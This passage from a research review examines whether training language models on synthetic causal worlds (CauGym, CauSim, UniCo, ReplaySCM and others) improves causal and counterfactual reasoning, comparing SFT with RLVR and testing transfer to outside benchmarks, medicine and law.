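Chen and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on the seven question types of their CauGym dataset. They gave the model a short round of SFT, known as a cold start, and then continued with one of five methods, using questions from a pool of 3,500. One method was more SFT, on solutions that the much larger DeepSeek-R1 wrote from an outline of the correct steps. In two others, DPO and KTO, the model learns from a fixed collection of good and bad solutions. In the last two, PPO and GRPO, which are forms of RLVR, it learns from its own new attempts.

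On the mathematical questions in CaLM, the original model scored 27.2%, and the cold start raised its score to 51.0%. DPO and KTO added little, reaching 52.4% and 57.4%. SFT reached 70.2%, PPO 92.1% and GRPO 93.5%. For comparison, o3 scored 55.4% and the full DeepSeek-R1 57.0%.

The comparison with o3 is less impressive than it looks, because Chen and colleagues built their training data by copying the way CaLM was built. The 14B model had therefore practised on the test's question templates and answer conventions, while o3 had not. Even the cold start, with only a small amount of data, raised accuracy on probability-of-necessity questions from 1.4% to 78.8%. Such a large jump suggests that the model was learning which formula and form of answer the test requires. Qwen3-235B, a far larger model, scored zero on four of the seven question types, which is hard to explain by weak reasoning alone.

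On the type of question with the apparently reversed answer key, the GRPO-trained model scores 90% and o3 scores 30%. If the reversal is common, some of that difference is because the GRPO-trained model learned the reversed answers.

CauGym's questions also supply less than a full causal model and ask for less calculation. The prompt gives the graph and just the probabilities that the solution needs, on average about four per training question. One example concerns students who have poor attendance and lack leadership skills. It asks for the highest possible share of them who would have had strong skills with excellent attendance. The prompt gives these figures:

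- Among students with excellent attendance, 67.51% have strong leadership skills.
- Students with both excellent attendance and strong skills make up 43.49% of all students.
- Students with poor attendance and weak skills make up 14.26% of all students.

Nothing in the graph influences attendance, so 67.51% of all students would have strong skills if everybody attended well. Students who already attend well and have strong skills account for 43.49 points of this, which leaves 24.02 points for everybody else. The group in question is only 14.26% of students, so all of them could be within those 24.02 points, and the upper bound is 100%. The hard part is setting up the calculation, which then needs only a few numbers and doesn't require inferring any background variable from a particular case.

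### Changing the exam

Chen and colleagues anticipated the concern that models might do well only because they had trained on similar questions, so they made five altered test sets from CaLM's question types. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, and the RLVR column shows the average of PPO and GRPO.

| Test | Cold start only | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CaLM questions | 51 | 70 | 93 |
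| Rephrased | 47 | 62 | 86 |
| Rephrased, without the line naming the quantity to compute | 34 | 40 | 90 |
| Only questions that require adjusting for a common cause | 39 | 54 | 84 |
| Two true but useless facts added | 50 | 66 | 90 |
| Two necessary facts removed | 52 | 54 | 82 |

The third row is the best evidence that RLVR taught more than the wording of the test. CaLM's questions normally include a line naming the quantity they are about, for instance "the natural indirect effect". Without that line, the SFT model loses 30 points and the RLVR models lose only about 3, which suggests that the RLVR models can mostly recognize the type of question from its content.

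This ability is fragile, though. Chen and colleagues trained one variant of the GRPO model without the reward for laying out its reasoning in a set format. It scored 94.1% on the original questions but 65.1% on the ones with the line removed. They call the decline marginal, which is true of most of their tests but not this one. A second variant, trained only on questions whose variables had meaningful names rather than four-letter nonsense ones, scored 89.1% and 52.7%. Models with similar scores on the original questions can therefore differ widely once the line is removed. The second result is also a good reason to include nonsense names in the training data.

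The full DeepSeek-R1, which had no CauGym training, scored higher on the rephrased set than on the original, at 65.2% against 57.0%. In the printed example, the original question asks whether high appearance would have been "more likely", and the rephrased version asks whether its probability would "be reduced". This change repairs the question, because "yes" is now the right answer. DeepSeek-R1 also did the rephrasing. If it repaired many questions this way, that would help explain why its own score rose while the scores of models trained on the reversed convention fell, but one example isn't enough to tell how often this happened.

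The test with missing facts is the weakest of the five. The team made it by removing necessary facts from its questions, and instructed the model to report a missing condition if a question can't be solved. A model that reported one every time would presumably score 100%. The other test sets don't offer this option, so the results don't show how often models report a missing condition when nothing is missing. A set that mixed complete and incomplete questions under the same instructions would be much more informative.

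CauGym training brought smaller gains on tests designed by other teams. The GRPO model improved from 57.7% to 71.9% on CLadder, from 43.3% to 47.2% on CLEAR (a test about causal graphs), and from 80.3% to 80.5% on CausalProbe-E. Its scores on general mathematics hardly changed.

### Where SFT still wins

SFT beat RLVR in only a few cases across the three studies. In Vashishtha and colleagues' study, it did so only with the 1.5B model on the form of code used in training. In Lu and colleagues' study, it did so with the 3B model on all three kinds of question, and with models of every size on the demanding counterfactuals. When Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with Mistral-7B, an older model, SFT beat RLVR by 42.1% to 36.3% on the questions with useless facts added.

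In most of these cases, the model was bad at the task before training. The 1.5B model gave the exact answer to 5.3% of the short if-else problems, and the largest models correctly answered about one in ten of the demanding counterfactuals. SFT can show a model solutions or answers that it would never produce itself, which RLVR cannot do. Chen and colleagues used SFT first to get the model started, then RLVR. There is no sharp threshold in starting accuracy, however. The 3B model of Vashishtha and colleagues started at only 11.8% and did slightly better with RLVR than with SFT.

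Lu and colleagues also tested how much of RLVR's lead over SFT came from training on reasoning, using the 7B model. They sampled 32 solutions to each training problem from the untrained model, kept the correct ones, and used those for SFT. The resulting model scored 75.8% on interventional questions, compared with 58.2% for SFT on bare answers and 90.4% for RLVR, so training on reasoning accounts for a little over half of the gap between bare-answer SFT and RLVR. On associational questions it made no difference overall, with both kinds of SFT at 40.4%.

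On the demanding counterfactuals, SFT on the model's own solutions scored 10.3%, below both SFT on bare answers (15.3%) and RLVR (13.6%). SFT therefore beat RLVR in this part of the study only when it trained the model to answer without reasoning. That advantage may not mean much, because the scoring accepts three neighbouring values, for example 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43 if the right answer is 0.42. A model whose errors were spread evenly between -0.10 and +0.10 would hit one of the three about 14% of the time, so rough but sensible estimates might score 15 to 18%.

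The disagreement also isn't about counterfactuals in general. Lu and colleagues tested their counterfactual-trained models on 790 easier counterfactual questions from CLadder, which have three or four variables and no randomness in their mechanisms. RLVR beat SFT by 84.9% to 61.1% at 7B and by 99.7% to 70.6% at 32B. Before SFT, the 32B model had scored 81.4% with direct answers, so training on bare answers made it worse at these problems. It had already scored 99.0% when allowed to reason, so RLVR had little room to improve it.

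Problems labeled "counterfactual" require very different amounts of work. Finding a catering fee takes one subtraction and one division, while Lu and colleagues ask the model to update its beliefs about several background variables at once and carry the result through a second copy of the world. RLVR worked well on the easier problems but did not teach these models to solve the harder one.

The comparison between RLVR and SFT is also uneven because none of the teams gave SFT a comparable amount of computation. In 1,500 training steps with 16 problems each, the RLVR models of Vashishtha and colleagues generated 576,000 solutions, while their SFT models learned from about 5,500. For the 7B model of Lu and colleagues, the same calculation gives 1.9 million sampled solutions, compared with 8,000 reference answers for SFT. The results show that RLVR does better than SFT when both are run as they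 normally are, but they don't isolate the cause.

### What the prompt already contains

The prompts in all of these experiments include causal knowledge that someone with a real question would have to find elsewhere. Lu and colleagues supply every mechanism and the rule for the background variables. Chen and colleagues supply the graph and the relevant probabilities, and say that their models are not meant as general-purpose systems for causal inference. Vashishtha and colleagues withhold a number but still specify, in the code or the story, how it affects the result.

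Ravi's lunch shows how much this helps. In the problem, the fee applies to each tray, which is why eleven trays would have cost $648.78. If the caterer instead charged a single delivery fee of $3 per order, the bill for six trays would still be $353.88, but eleven trays would have cost $646.28. A model given only the bill and the price list could not tell which answer was right, however well it had learned to calculate.

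## Does the training carry over to questions from outside the generator?

The tests so far mostly stayed close to the training questions. Tests can move further away by changing the variable names, then the wording, then the team that writes the test, and finally the subject, which can be everyday life, medicine or law. CauSim, by Astorga and colleagues, and UniCo, by Dai and colleagues, together cover most of this range. The gains tend to shrink as the tests become less like the training questions, and the medical and legal results don't show whether the answers became more accurate.

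### New names for the variables

CauSim trains mainly on worlds with nonsense names. GPT-5 wrote these worlds as programs, adding one variable at a time. For each variable, it first worked only from a summary of the existing program to write a plan that named the new variable, its direct causes and its direct effects. It then wrote the code in response to a second request, which showed it only the parts of the program affected by the change.

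The small steps help because GPT-5 made many mistakes when it wrote large worlds all at once. It produced a connected world of 20 variables in 50 of 100 attempts, and 44 of the 50 failures had the wrong number of variables.

Astorga and colleagues kept every intermediate version, so they had worlds of every size from one to ten variables. They first had the language model Qwen2.5-3B solve questions about two-variable worlds, then fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions. Next, they trained the improved model on worlds with four, six and eight variables. With the same number of questions, this sequence worked better than training only on the smallest worlds or only on the largest.

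They tested the trained model on new nonsense worlds and on the medical worlds reserved for testing. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on the first attempt.

| Model | Nonsense worlds | Medical worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 14.73 | 18.26 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, after training | 39.18 | 31.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no causal training | 22.48 | 28.90 |
| Qwen3-4B, no causal training | 25.83 | 39.59 |
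| GPT-5.5, no CauSim training | 44.73 | 60.88 |

The 3B model gained 24 points on nonsense worlds and 13 on medical ones, so about half of the improvement carried over to the medical worlds. All the models without CauSim training do better on medical worlds than on nonsense ones, perhaps because familiar names make a program easier to follow. The trained model still does better on nonsense worlds. Switching to the newer Qwen3-4B would have improved results on the medical questions more than the training did.

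The trained model comes closest to GPT-5.5 on counterfactual questions about nonsense worlds, where it scores 43.5% and GPT-5.5 scores 44.4%. On interventional questions, it scores 34.9% and GPT-5.5 scores 45.0%. Counterfactual questions may be easier to learn because they include a record of what actually happened, and the model can copy any value that the change doesn't affect.

GPT-5 also wrote the medical worlds, by the same procedure, and only their vocabulary is medical. In one of them, a patient with no exposure to an infection has "no infection", one with low exposure is "colonized", and anyone else is "infected". A model can answer by following the stated rule, without knowing any medicine.

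Changing which model writes the worlds seems to matter less. In a separate experiment, Astorga and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write its own training worlds, then tested it on worlds written by GPT-5. Averaged over the ten world sizes, its counterfactual accuracy rose from 28.6% to 34.3%, compared with 36.3% after training on GPT-5's worlds. But both models worked from the same kind of instructions, so their worlds probably had much in common.

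### From code to prose

Astorga and colleagues turned medical worlds into prose and tested several versions of the 3B model on them. Before training, the model averaged 12% across the world sizes. Training on nonsense worlds in prose raised this to 19%, and training on nonsense worlds in code raised it further, to 31%, even though the test was in prose. A model that trained on code first and prose second reached 34%, but it had also seen twice as many questions.

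This prose is nearly a line-by-line description of code. A typical passage names a variable, states which function produces it, lists the function's inputs and goes through its "if" conditions in order. Few medical texts are written this way. Larger worlds also remain difficult. Even the best of these models answered only about 20% of the questions on ten-variable worlds correctly, up from 2%.

For Llama 3.2 3B, which is from a different model family, changing the subject reduced the gain from training much more than changing the form did. After training on nonsense worlds in code, the model improved from 10.6% to 40.6% on new nonsense worlds in code, from 11.4% to 37.0% on nonsense worlds in prose, and from 9.5% to 26.5% on medical worlds in code.

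Form matters more in UniCo, whose stories are harder to turn back into rules. The story about the bishop, for instance, spreads its probabilities across several paragraphs on politics and public opinion. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 examples in only one form, either symbols, code or prose. On average, accuracy rose by 20.4 points on questions in that form, but by only 7.6 points on questions in the other two.

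They also tried restricting the training to associational, interventional or counterfactual questions. Interventional questions worked best, but the model trained on them still scored 5.7 points lower than one trained on a mixture of the same size. The mixture raised accuracy by an average of 23.7 points across all forms and question levels, while specialized training raised it by an average of only 19.2 points on the form or level it specialized in. Training on varied questions therefore seems to help with familiar kinds of question as well as new ones.

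Training on the full set raised Qwen3-4B from 24.2% to 51.2% on new questions from UniCo's generator, and Qwen3-8B from 25.1% to 53.0%. Qwen3-32B, without this training, scored 34.9%. The 4B model improved much more on whether a set of variables is enough to adjust for common causes (38.2% to 84.0%) than on counterfactual probabilities (21.6% to 33.4%), the type that includes the question about the bishop who kept his post.

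### Tests that other teams built

Astorga and colleagues took outside problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and from ASIA, CANCER and SURVEY, three small textbook probability networks. They first converted these into Python programs like those used in training, so the problems had new content in a familiar format. Training raised the 3B model's counterfactual accuracy from 23.1% to 36.4% on the GSM8K problems. Accuracy also rose from 6% to 19% on ASIA, from 7% to 15% on CANCER and from 2% to 8% on SURVEY, with 100 questions for each network.

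The team also tested the model on GSM8K problems written in ordinary prose that left some of the mechanisms partly unspecified. Counterfactual accuracy rose from 12.2% to 18.9%, so some of the benefit remained without the familiar format. Interventional accuracy rose less, from 14.1% to 15.8%.

These gains mostly disappear when the model can try each question several times. After training, it answered 15.5% of all ASIA questions correctly on the first attempt, up from 4.0%. But the share it answered correctly at least once in several attempts rose only from 22.0% to 23.5%, and by less than three points on the other three tests. Training apparently made the model more reliable at finding answers it could already find occasionally. That is useful, and it is what one would expect from a method that learns only from the model's own successes.

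The variety of the training worlds may also matter. The team made two training sets with a simple program instead of GPT-5. In one, each variable with causes was an OR of its inputs, and in the other, it was an exclusive OR. Average counterfactual accuracy on the four outside tests was 10.8% without training, 11.2% and 12.0% after training on these two sets, and 18.2% after training on GPT-5's worlds. A hand-written generator with many kinds of rule might well have done better, so this comparison doesn't show that a language model has to write the worlds.

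Dai and colleagues tested their models on seven outside benchmarks and compared UniCo with two other training sets, CDCR and CauGym. The results below are for Qwen3-4B. They are F1 scores for Com², Executable Counterfactuals and Corr2Cause, and accuracy for the other benchmarks.

| Test | Untrained | CDCR | CauGym | UniCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH (commonsense) | 46.0 | 43.0 | 47.0 | 55.2 |
| Com² (commonsense) | 72.9 | 69.5 | 72.6 | 74.6 |
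| CaLM | 59.3 | 46.3 | 65.5 | 70.3 |
| CLadder | 71.2 | 82.0 | 75.2 | 79.0 |
| Executable Counterfactuals | 59.3 | 32.4 | 58.6 | 76.7 |
| Corr2Cause | 32.3 | 31.8 | 39.4 | 47.7 |
| CounterBench | 67.6 | 70.4 | 62.8 | 73.2 |
| Average | 58.4 | 53.6 | 60.2 | 68.1 |

UniCo raises the average score by almost ten points, but five of the seven tests are formal exercises much like UniCo itself. CaLM and CLadder include many of the same question types. Executable Counterfactuals shares some authors with UniCo and contributes only its if-else problems. Corr2Cause is less similar, because it lists correlations and asks whether a causal claim follows from them. The 15-point gain on Corr2Cause is good evidence that the training taught more than one question format. The average gain is 11.4 points on the five formal tests, compared with 5.5 on the two commonsense tests.

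CDCR, which reuses part of CLadder, shows that causal training can also lower a model's score on another benchmark. Its training raised Qwen3-4B's score on CLadder to 82.0%, the best in the table, but cut its score on Executable Counterfactuals from 59.3% to 32.4%. Qwen3-8B's score on Executable Counterfactuals fell from 60.1% to 36.6%.

Repetition may be part of the cause. Dai and colleagues trained for the same number of steps on all three sets, so a model went through the smaller sets more times. The effect also depends on the model. Olmo-3-7B's overall average rose slightly with CDCR, and its CounterBench score reached 77.1%, compared with 59.5% with UniCo.

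### Everyday questions

The two commonsense tests don't supply the causal rules, so a model has to combine the story with general knowledge about the world, as people do with real questions. BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, contributes 200 questions about causal judgement and about necessary and sufficient conditions. Com² contributes 991 questions built around graphs of events and changes to a scenario.

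| Model | BBEH before | BBEH after | Com² before | Com² after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.0 | 55.2 | 72.9 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.0 | 54.5 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 48.8 | 51.0 | 77.6 | 76.7 |

The largest gain, 9.2 points on BBEH, is about 18 more correct answers out of 200. Olmo-3-7B gained about four correct answers on BBEH and got slightly worse on Com². The results are modest, but the two Qwen models improved on both tests even though the training contained no questions of this kind.

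It isn't clear that causal training is the reason for the improvement. UniCo's worked solutions come from larger models, and imitating those models might improve a small model's general reasoning. A control group trained on the same larger models' solutions to ordinary mathematics problems would help separate the two explanations. Dai and colleagues don't include one, and the two training sets they compare with UniCo are also causal.

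The answer keys also have limits, because tests of causal judgement normally mark an answer correct if it matches what most people say about the story.

Everyday accounts also contain errors and gaps. In *NoisyCausal*, Xu and Fu (2026) generate stories from small causal worlds and then corrupt them, for example by adding an irrelevant fact or changing a value. The correct answer still comes from the uncorrupted world. GPT-4, now an old model, scored 62.8% on clean stories. Its score fell to 54.0% when a hidden common cause influenced the events and to 50.1% when a cause and its effect had swapped values.

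Xu and Fu's remedy is a prompting method in which the language model first lists the variables and draws a causal graph, then uses the graph to answer. This scored 80.7% on the clean stories, but only 60.9% when they substituted a randomly rewired graph. On CLadder, the method reached 82.3% without any tuning for that test, compared with 62.0% for GPT-4 on its own. A better prompt might therefore provide some of the improvement that training brings, but the comparison by Dai and colleagues doesn't test this.

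### Medicine and law

UniCo's most striking result comes from real professional material. Dai and colleagues tested models on RFEval, which has about 1,000 questions each on medical research, legal decisions and tables of data. It measures faithfulness, meaning whether a model's written reasoning leads to its answer. The percentages below are the share of questions each model answered faithfully before and after UniCo training.

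| Model | Medical | Legal | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 31.2 → 94.6 | 75.0 → 87.1 | 77.0 → 92.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.4 → 90.5 | 85.2 → 88.9 | 82.1 → 92.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 71.0 → 81.6 | 56.4 → 67.5 | 75.9 → 88.0 |

In the test, the model first answers a question and gives its reasoning. It then receives an altered piece of reasoning about the same question and continues from there. To count as faithful, the model must keep to a consistent position both times, and the altered reasoning must change its own reasoning or its answer. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges each step.

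In one legal question, a man agrees to pay a videographer $10,000 to film a wedding and receives a bill for $15,000, including $5,000 for high-definition equipment. The model must choose the best argument for the extra charge. It is given reasoning that supports option B, the argument that an oral promise to pay more would add to the written contract without contradicting it. The untrained Qwen3-4B repeated this point but chose option C, while the trained model chose B.

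Nearly all of the 4B model's medical improvement is of this kind. It failed to hold a consistent position after the alteration in 64.1% of medical cases before training and in 3.0% after training. The average gain across the whole table is 20 points, but much of that comes from the two Qwen models' medical scores. The other seven gains average about 11 points.

None of this measures whether the answers are right. A model that follows a bad argument to a wrong conclusion can count as faithful if its reasoning and answer agree. Consistency makes a model's reasoning easier for a doctor or lawyer to check. A tendency to continue whatever argument it receives would be less desirable, but the score doesn't distinguish that from consistency.

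Dai and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the medical, legal or table questions. They say that their evidence outside causal tasks is limited to faithfulness, and that they don't claim broad gains on general-purpose tests. The medical questions come from PubMedQA and are about the findings of published research, so most of them probably aren't counterfactual. The result is evidence that UniCo training changes how models reason about real material, but not that it makes them better at judging what would have happened to a patient.

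### Where real answers can be checked

Synthetic training can improve accuracy on real text when the questions have correct answers. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on questions that programs generate from fixed rules, such as puzzles about invented families. The trained language models improved on every real-world benchmark in the study, including HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Training on real questions of the same kind worked better, but they are expensive to collect.

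In both settings of that study, the model has the same task of finding the relevant facts and connecting them. A real counterfactual question also depends on facts that no document records, such as the soil quality of a particular field or the reason a patient recovered. Success on HotpotQA is therefore an encouraging sign that language models can transfer a method of reasoning, but we can learn little from it about how they fill in unrecorded facts.

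The evidence is less encouraging when a system has to find the causal structure itself. Supervised causal learning trains networks on synthetic data to recover the causal graph behind a dataset. *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning* (2026) reports that networks with competitive scores on synthetic benchmarks did not reach comparable accuracy on the Sachs dataset, which contains measurements of signalling proteins in human cells.

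Performance also dropped substantially within synthetic data when the test differed from the training in only one respect: the shape of the graph, the type of causal rule or the distribution of the noise. The model also failed on new combinations of settings it had seen separately during training. These networks work on data tables, so the result may not apply to language models that read stories. But it suggests that a generator can include every feature of a real problem and still not prepare a model for the way those features occur together.

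## Can language models work out a causal structure they are not given?

A farmer who asks how irrigation would have affected a field's yield does not supply an equation for it. Before any calculation, someone has to decide which variables matter, which affect which others, and how. Most of the training described so far skips this step.

A rough calculation shows how much working out the structure could matter. Suppose a language model works out the right structure for 60% of real questions, and then calculates correctly half the time. Ignoring lucky guesses, it answers 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the questions correctly. If training in synthetic worlds raises the accuracy of the calculation from 50% to 95%, the overall score rises to 0.6 × 0.95 = 57%. Perfecting the calculation would then add only 3 points, for a maximum of 60%, while getting the structure right for 80% of questions would add 19.

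These percentages are invented, but the same limit applies whenever both steps have to succeed. Tests with yes/no answers can hide this limit. If the wrong structure still leads to the right answer half the time, the score in this example rises from 57% to 77%.

### Rebuilding a world from its experiments

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests whether language models can find the causal structure themselves. The test has 1,300 problems about small worlds in which every variable is 0 or 1. Each problem contains tables from several experiments, showing what happened to the other variables when certain variables were fixed. The model must write a rule for every variable that has causes in the world, using operators such as "and", "or" and "not".

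A program then runs the rules under the same experiments and under others the model has not seen. For example, if Y is always the opposite of R, the rule "Y = not R" gives the right value whether R was left alone or set to 1, while "Y = R" fails both times. Any rules that produce the right values pass, however the model writes them. The worlds have no hidden variables or randomness, so this is a fairly easy version of the problem.

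Batzoglou tests models on the same 100 worlds with different amounts of help. The prompt either lists the variables in causal order, hides that order, or hides both the order and which variables are roots (variables that nothing else in the world causes). The table shows how often, in per cent, each model's rules reproduced all the experiments in the prompt.

| Model | Order given | Order hidden | Order and roots hidden |
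|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 62 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58 | 28 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37 | 11 | 4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30 | 17 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 21 | 2 |

Hiding the order or the roots sharply lowered most models' scores, as Batzoglou concludes, but GPT-5.4 could still fit the experiments when only the order was hidden. Its score fell sharply only when the roots were hidden too. It then identified the right roots in 24 of the 100 worlds and fitted all the experiments in 8 of those 24, so its result is an example of the two-step calculation above. That 33% success rate was well below the 62% it reached when the prompt named the roots.

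The models do even worse if their rules must also reproduce every new experiment. With the roots hidden, GPT-5.4 managed this in 2% of the worlds, and the best language model, Grok 4.20, in 5%. A conventional search program managed it in 56%, so the tables often contain enough information to find working rules that the language models missed. However, Batzoglou did not let the models use tools or revise their answers after checking them. A model that can run code could write its own search program, and newer models may also do better without one.

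Some solutions failed on new experiments because different rules can fit the same tables. On the larger set of 250 worlds with the order hidden, fewer than half of the GPT-5.4 solutions that fitted the original experiments also reproduced all the new ones. Batzoglou then added experiments to the 100 matched worlds until they ruled out every alternative rule his searches had found. After that, every language-model solution that fitted the experiments in the prompt also passed the new ones. The extra evidence removed much of the ambiguity, but hiding the order still made the problems harder.

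Models score much higher when partly correct graphs get credit. With the order hidden, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 89% for identifying direct causes, but it got all of them right in only 28% of the worlds. One missing arrow can make a counterfactual answer wrong if the effect in question runs through it.

The models also did far better when they were given a working causal model. In another version of the task, the prompt supplies one set of rules that fits the experiments. The language model must produce a different set that also fits, and propose an experiment that would distinguish the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 95% of the worlds with hidden order, although it had found fitting rules by itself in only 11% of them. The tasks aren't equally hard, since a small edit to the supplied rules may be enough. But the result shows that Gemini could write valid rules and reason about experiments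 once it had a structure to work with.

### Learning rules from examples

ReplaySCM puts all the evidence in the prompt, but language models get most of their knowledge from training. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (ICLR 2026) describes a test closer to ordinary training. A generator creates a world with a known graph and logical rules, then writes text describing cases from it. The researchers fine-tune language models on these descriptions and test them on simple predictions and on associational and interventional questions.

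The models learned individual rules. They also coped with a change in how often different situations occurred, as long as the training data included some examples of the new mix. But they struggled to combine rules into chains they had not seen. On the farm, a model like this might learn that irrigation raises soil moisture and that moisture raises yield, but fail to work out how irrigation affects yield. The models also struggled with scenarios that had a new structure, and with applying what they had learned from one type of task to a related one.

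None of the questions in that test were counterfactual, so the models never had to infer the background variables of a particular case. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, study that skill in small transformers, the kind of network on which most language models are built. They train the networks on sequences of numbers from worlds of the form

Y = βX + U

where U is the background variable. The network sees a series of pairs of X and Y, a marker that points to one of the pairs, and a new value of X. It must predict what Y would have been in the marked case. The value of β changes from one sequence to the next, and the network never receives it.

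Suppose X is the number of bags of fertilizer on a field and Y is the yield. One field received 3 bags and yielded 7, and we want to know what it would have yielded with 5. If the other fields show that each bag adds 2, then U for this field is 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, and the answer is 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. The network doesn't have to calculate U explicitly, because the same answer follows from

y′ = y + β(x′ − x)

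where x and y are the recorded values, and x′ and y′ the hypothetical ones.

Miller and colleagues prove that a similar shortcut exists whenever the observed outcome and the contribution of X uniquely determine the background value. This covers worlds in which the background variable is added to the rest of the formula or multiplies it, but not programs that return a remainder after division.

With enough examples in the prompt, a 12-layer transformer came close to the lowest possible error on new sequences. Three types of recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, also learned the task but needed more examples. When Miller and colleagues removed the transformer's attention layers, which copy information from one position to another, it did no better than guessing the average. Spreading the same number of attention heads over more layers reduced the error,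 probably because the network has to find the marked pair, estimate β and combine the two.

More varied training worlds also helped, even when the test worlds came from a different distribution. In a harder task with simulated populations of predators and prey, the networks had to infer the random disturbances in one history and replay them from a different starting point. All of them learned to do this, and the transformer did no better than the others.

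This is good evidence that networks can learn abduction from examples, but all the regression worlds have the same causal graph, with one arrow from X to Y and no hidden common cause. The network only has to work out how much difference the fertilizer makes, not whether the fertilizer or the soil is responsible.

### When records and experiments disagree

A hidden common cause can make a helpful treatment look harmful, for instance if farmers put most of their fertilizer on their worst fields. A system could detect this from a few controlled trials, but only if it gives them more weight than the ordinary records.

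*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) tests this with 50 synthetic worlds in which Y tends to be low when X is high, although raising X actually raises Y. Xun trained three small transformers from scratch to predict Y after an intervention on X. The first received ordinary observations, the second received both observations and experiments on X, and the third received only experiments. The table shows the number of worlds in which each network found the right direction of the effect.

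| Evidence in the prompt | Right direction | Little or no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and experiments | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Experiments only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

Chance variation in the evidence would produce about four wrong answers, the number in the last row. The middle row is more surprising because that network had experimental evidence and still got the direction wrong in 19 worlds.

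The networks had different training, so the table alone doesn't show whether the middle one lacked the skill or failed to use it. Xun therefore removed the observations from that network's prompt without retraining it, and it got the direction right in 7 of 9 worlds. In a larger test with four experiments in the prompt, it was right in 31 of 37 worlds with one observation, 22 with two, and 17 with four. The network had learned to use experiments, but the observations overrode them.

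Xun points out that it is reasonable for a model to learn to follow the observations in these worlds, since most pairs of variables have no hidden common cause and their correlation gives the right direction. Training on a typical mixture of questions can therefore reward a shortcut that fails on the questions that require causal reasoning.

The networks that had trained with experiments also became biased towards positive answers, because all of the generator's designated effects were positive. Xun tested them on 50 worlds from CLadder, converted into the same format. Of the 27 worlds where the true effect was negative, one network got the direction wrong in 25 and the other in 24. Retraining with both positive and negative effects helped the experiments-only network in the generator's own worlds, but the bias towards positive answers on CLadder barely changed.

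The networks in the main experiment have only about 26 million parameters, and all their training worlds come from one family. Xun also trained versions with 930 million parameters. Of these larger networks, the one with mixed evidence still got the direction wrong more often than the one with only experiments, in 14 of 44 worlds compared with 3 of 50. But both responded much more weakly to interventions than the smaller networks did, so it is hard to know what a full-sized language model would do.

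### Choosing the experiment

In all of these tests, somebody else chose the experiments, but an older line of research trains the system to choose them itself. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network by reinforcement learning on many small causal worlds. The network learned to pick informative interventions in new worlds and use the results to earn rewards.

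In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) asked whether a system could learn to experiment without practising. As Xun summarizes their work, agents can learn strategies for experimenting from purely passive data, provided that they can intervene when tested. Natural-language explanations helped them generalize even when the competing causes could not be separated in the training data. This is relevant to language models because their initial training consists mostly of reading text written by people.

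Later work has brought the idea to conversational language models. *CausalLink* (Feng and Rudzicz, 2025) tests them interactively in invented environments, including one with moving geometric shapes. It defines causal relations among the objects in advance, and the model has to find the right intervention. Batzoglou suggests a similar extension of ReplaySCM, in which models would propose experiments, see the results and revise their rules. Other researchers train networks to estimate effects directly from tables of data, without choosing any experiments.

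### Reading causes out of a text

Most people who ask a language model about an event describe it in words. In the easiest case, the description states every causal link and the model only has to read it correctly. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* that models can make mistakes even then. They generated chains of events, had a language model turn each chain into a story, and asked whether one event in the story caused another. Three graduate students who saw only the stories recovered the right chain more than 98% of the time.

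The models often assumed that the event mentioned first was the cause. In a typical story, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser, but the text mentions the fundraiser first. Accuracy was much lower for such stories than for those told in causal order, and it generally fell as the chains grew longer.

The other problem was that models relied on remembered knowledge instead of the story. In one story, a stressful job makes a woman lose sleep, and losing sleep makes her happier. A model that relies on general knowledge will answer that the job did not make her happier, although the story implies that it did. Yamin and colleagues also built stories from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims from Wikipedia and other web pages. The table gives percentage accuracy by whether the causal link agreed with the model's prior knowledge.

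| Story | Asked directly | Asked to reason step by step | Graph extracted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, agrees | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Written by a model, conflicts | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Real sentences, agrees | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| Real sentences, conflicts | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped only a little when there was a conflict. It helped more to have the model write down the whole causal graph, then get the answer by following the graph's arrows without consulting the model again. This also fixed most of the trouble with event order. But when the model received both the graph and the original story, the benefit disappeared for stories told in reverse. The models could extract the right structure but didn't reliably use it when they also had the story.

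The main model in that study, GPT-4o, is now old, and newer ones may have less trouble with such stories. But there is more recent evidence that models rely on familiar words. *Caliper* (2026) replaced meaningful variable names in causal questions with placeholders, and accuracy fell in 39 of 40 combinations of model and test. The models included leading ones from 2024 to 2026. Some of this drop is to be expected, because part of the evidence comes from CRASS, a set of "what if" questions about everyday situations, which a person would also find harder without knowing what the words referred to.

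Real questions often require background knowledge, because descriptions leave so much out. A farmer may not bother to mention that crops need water. It is hard to use this knowledge to fill the gaps without letting it replace what the person said.

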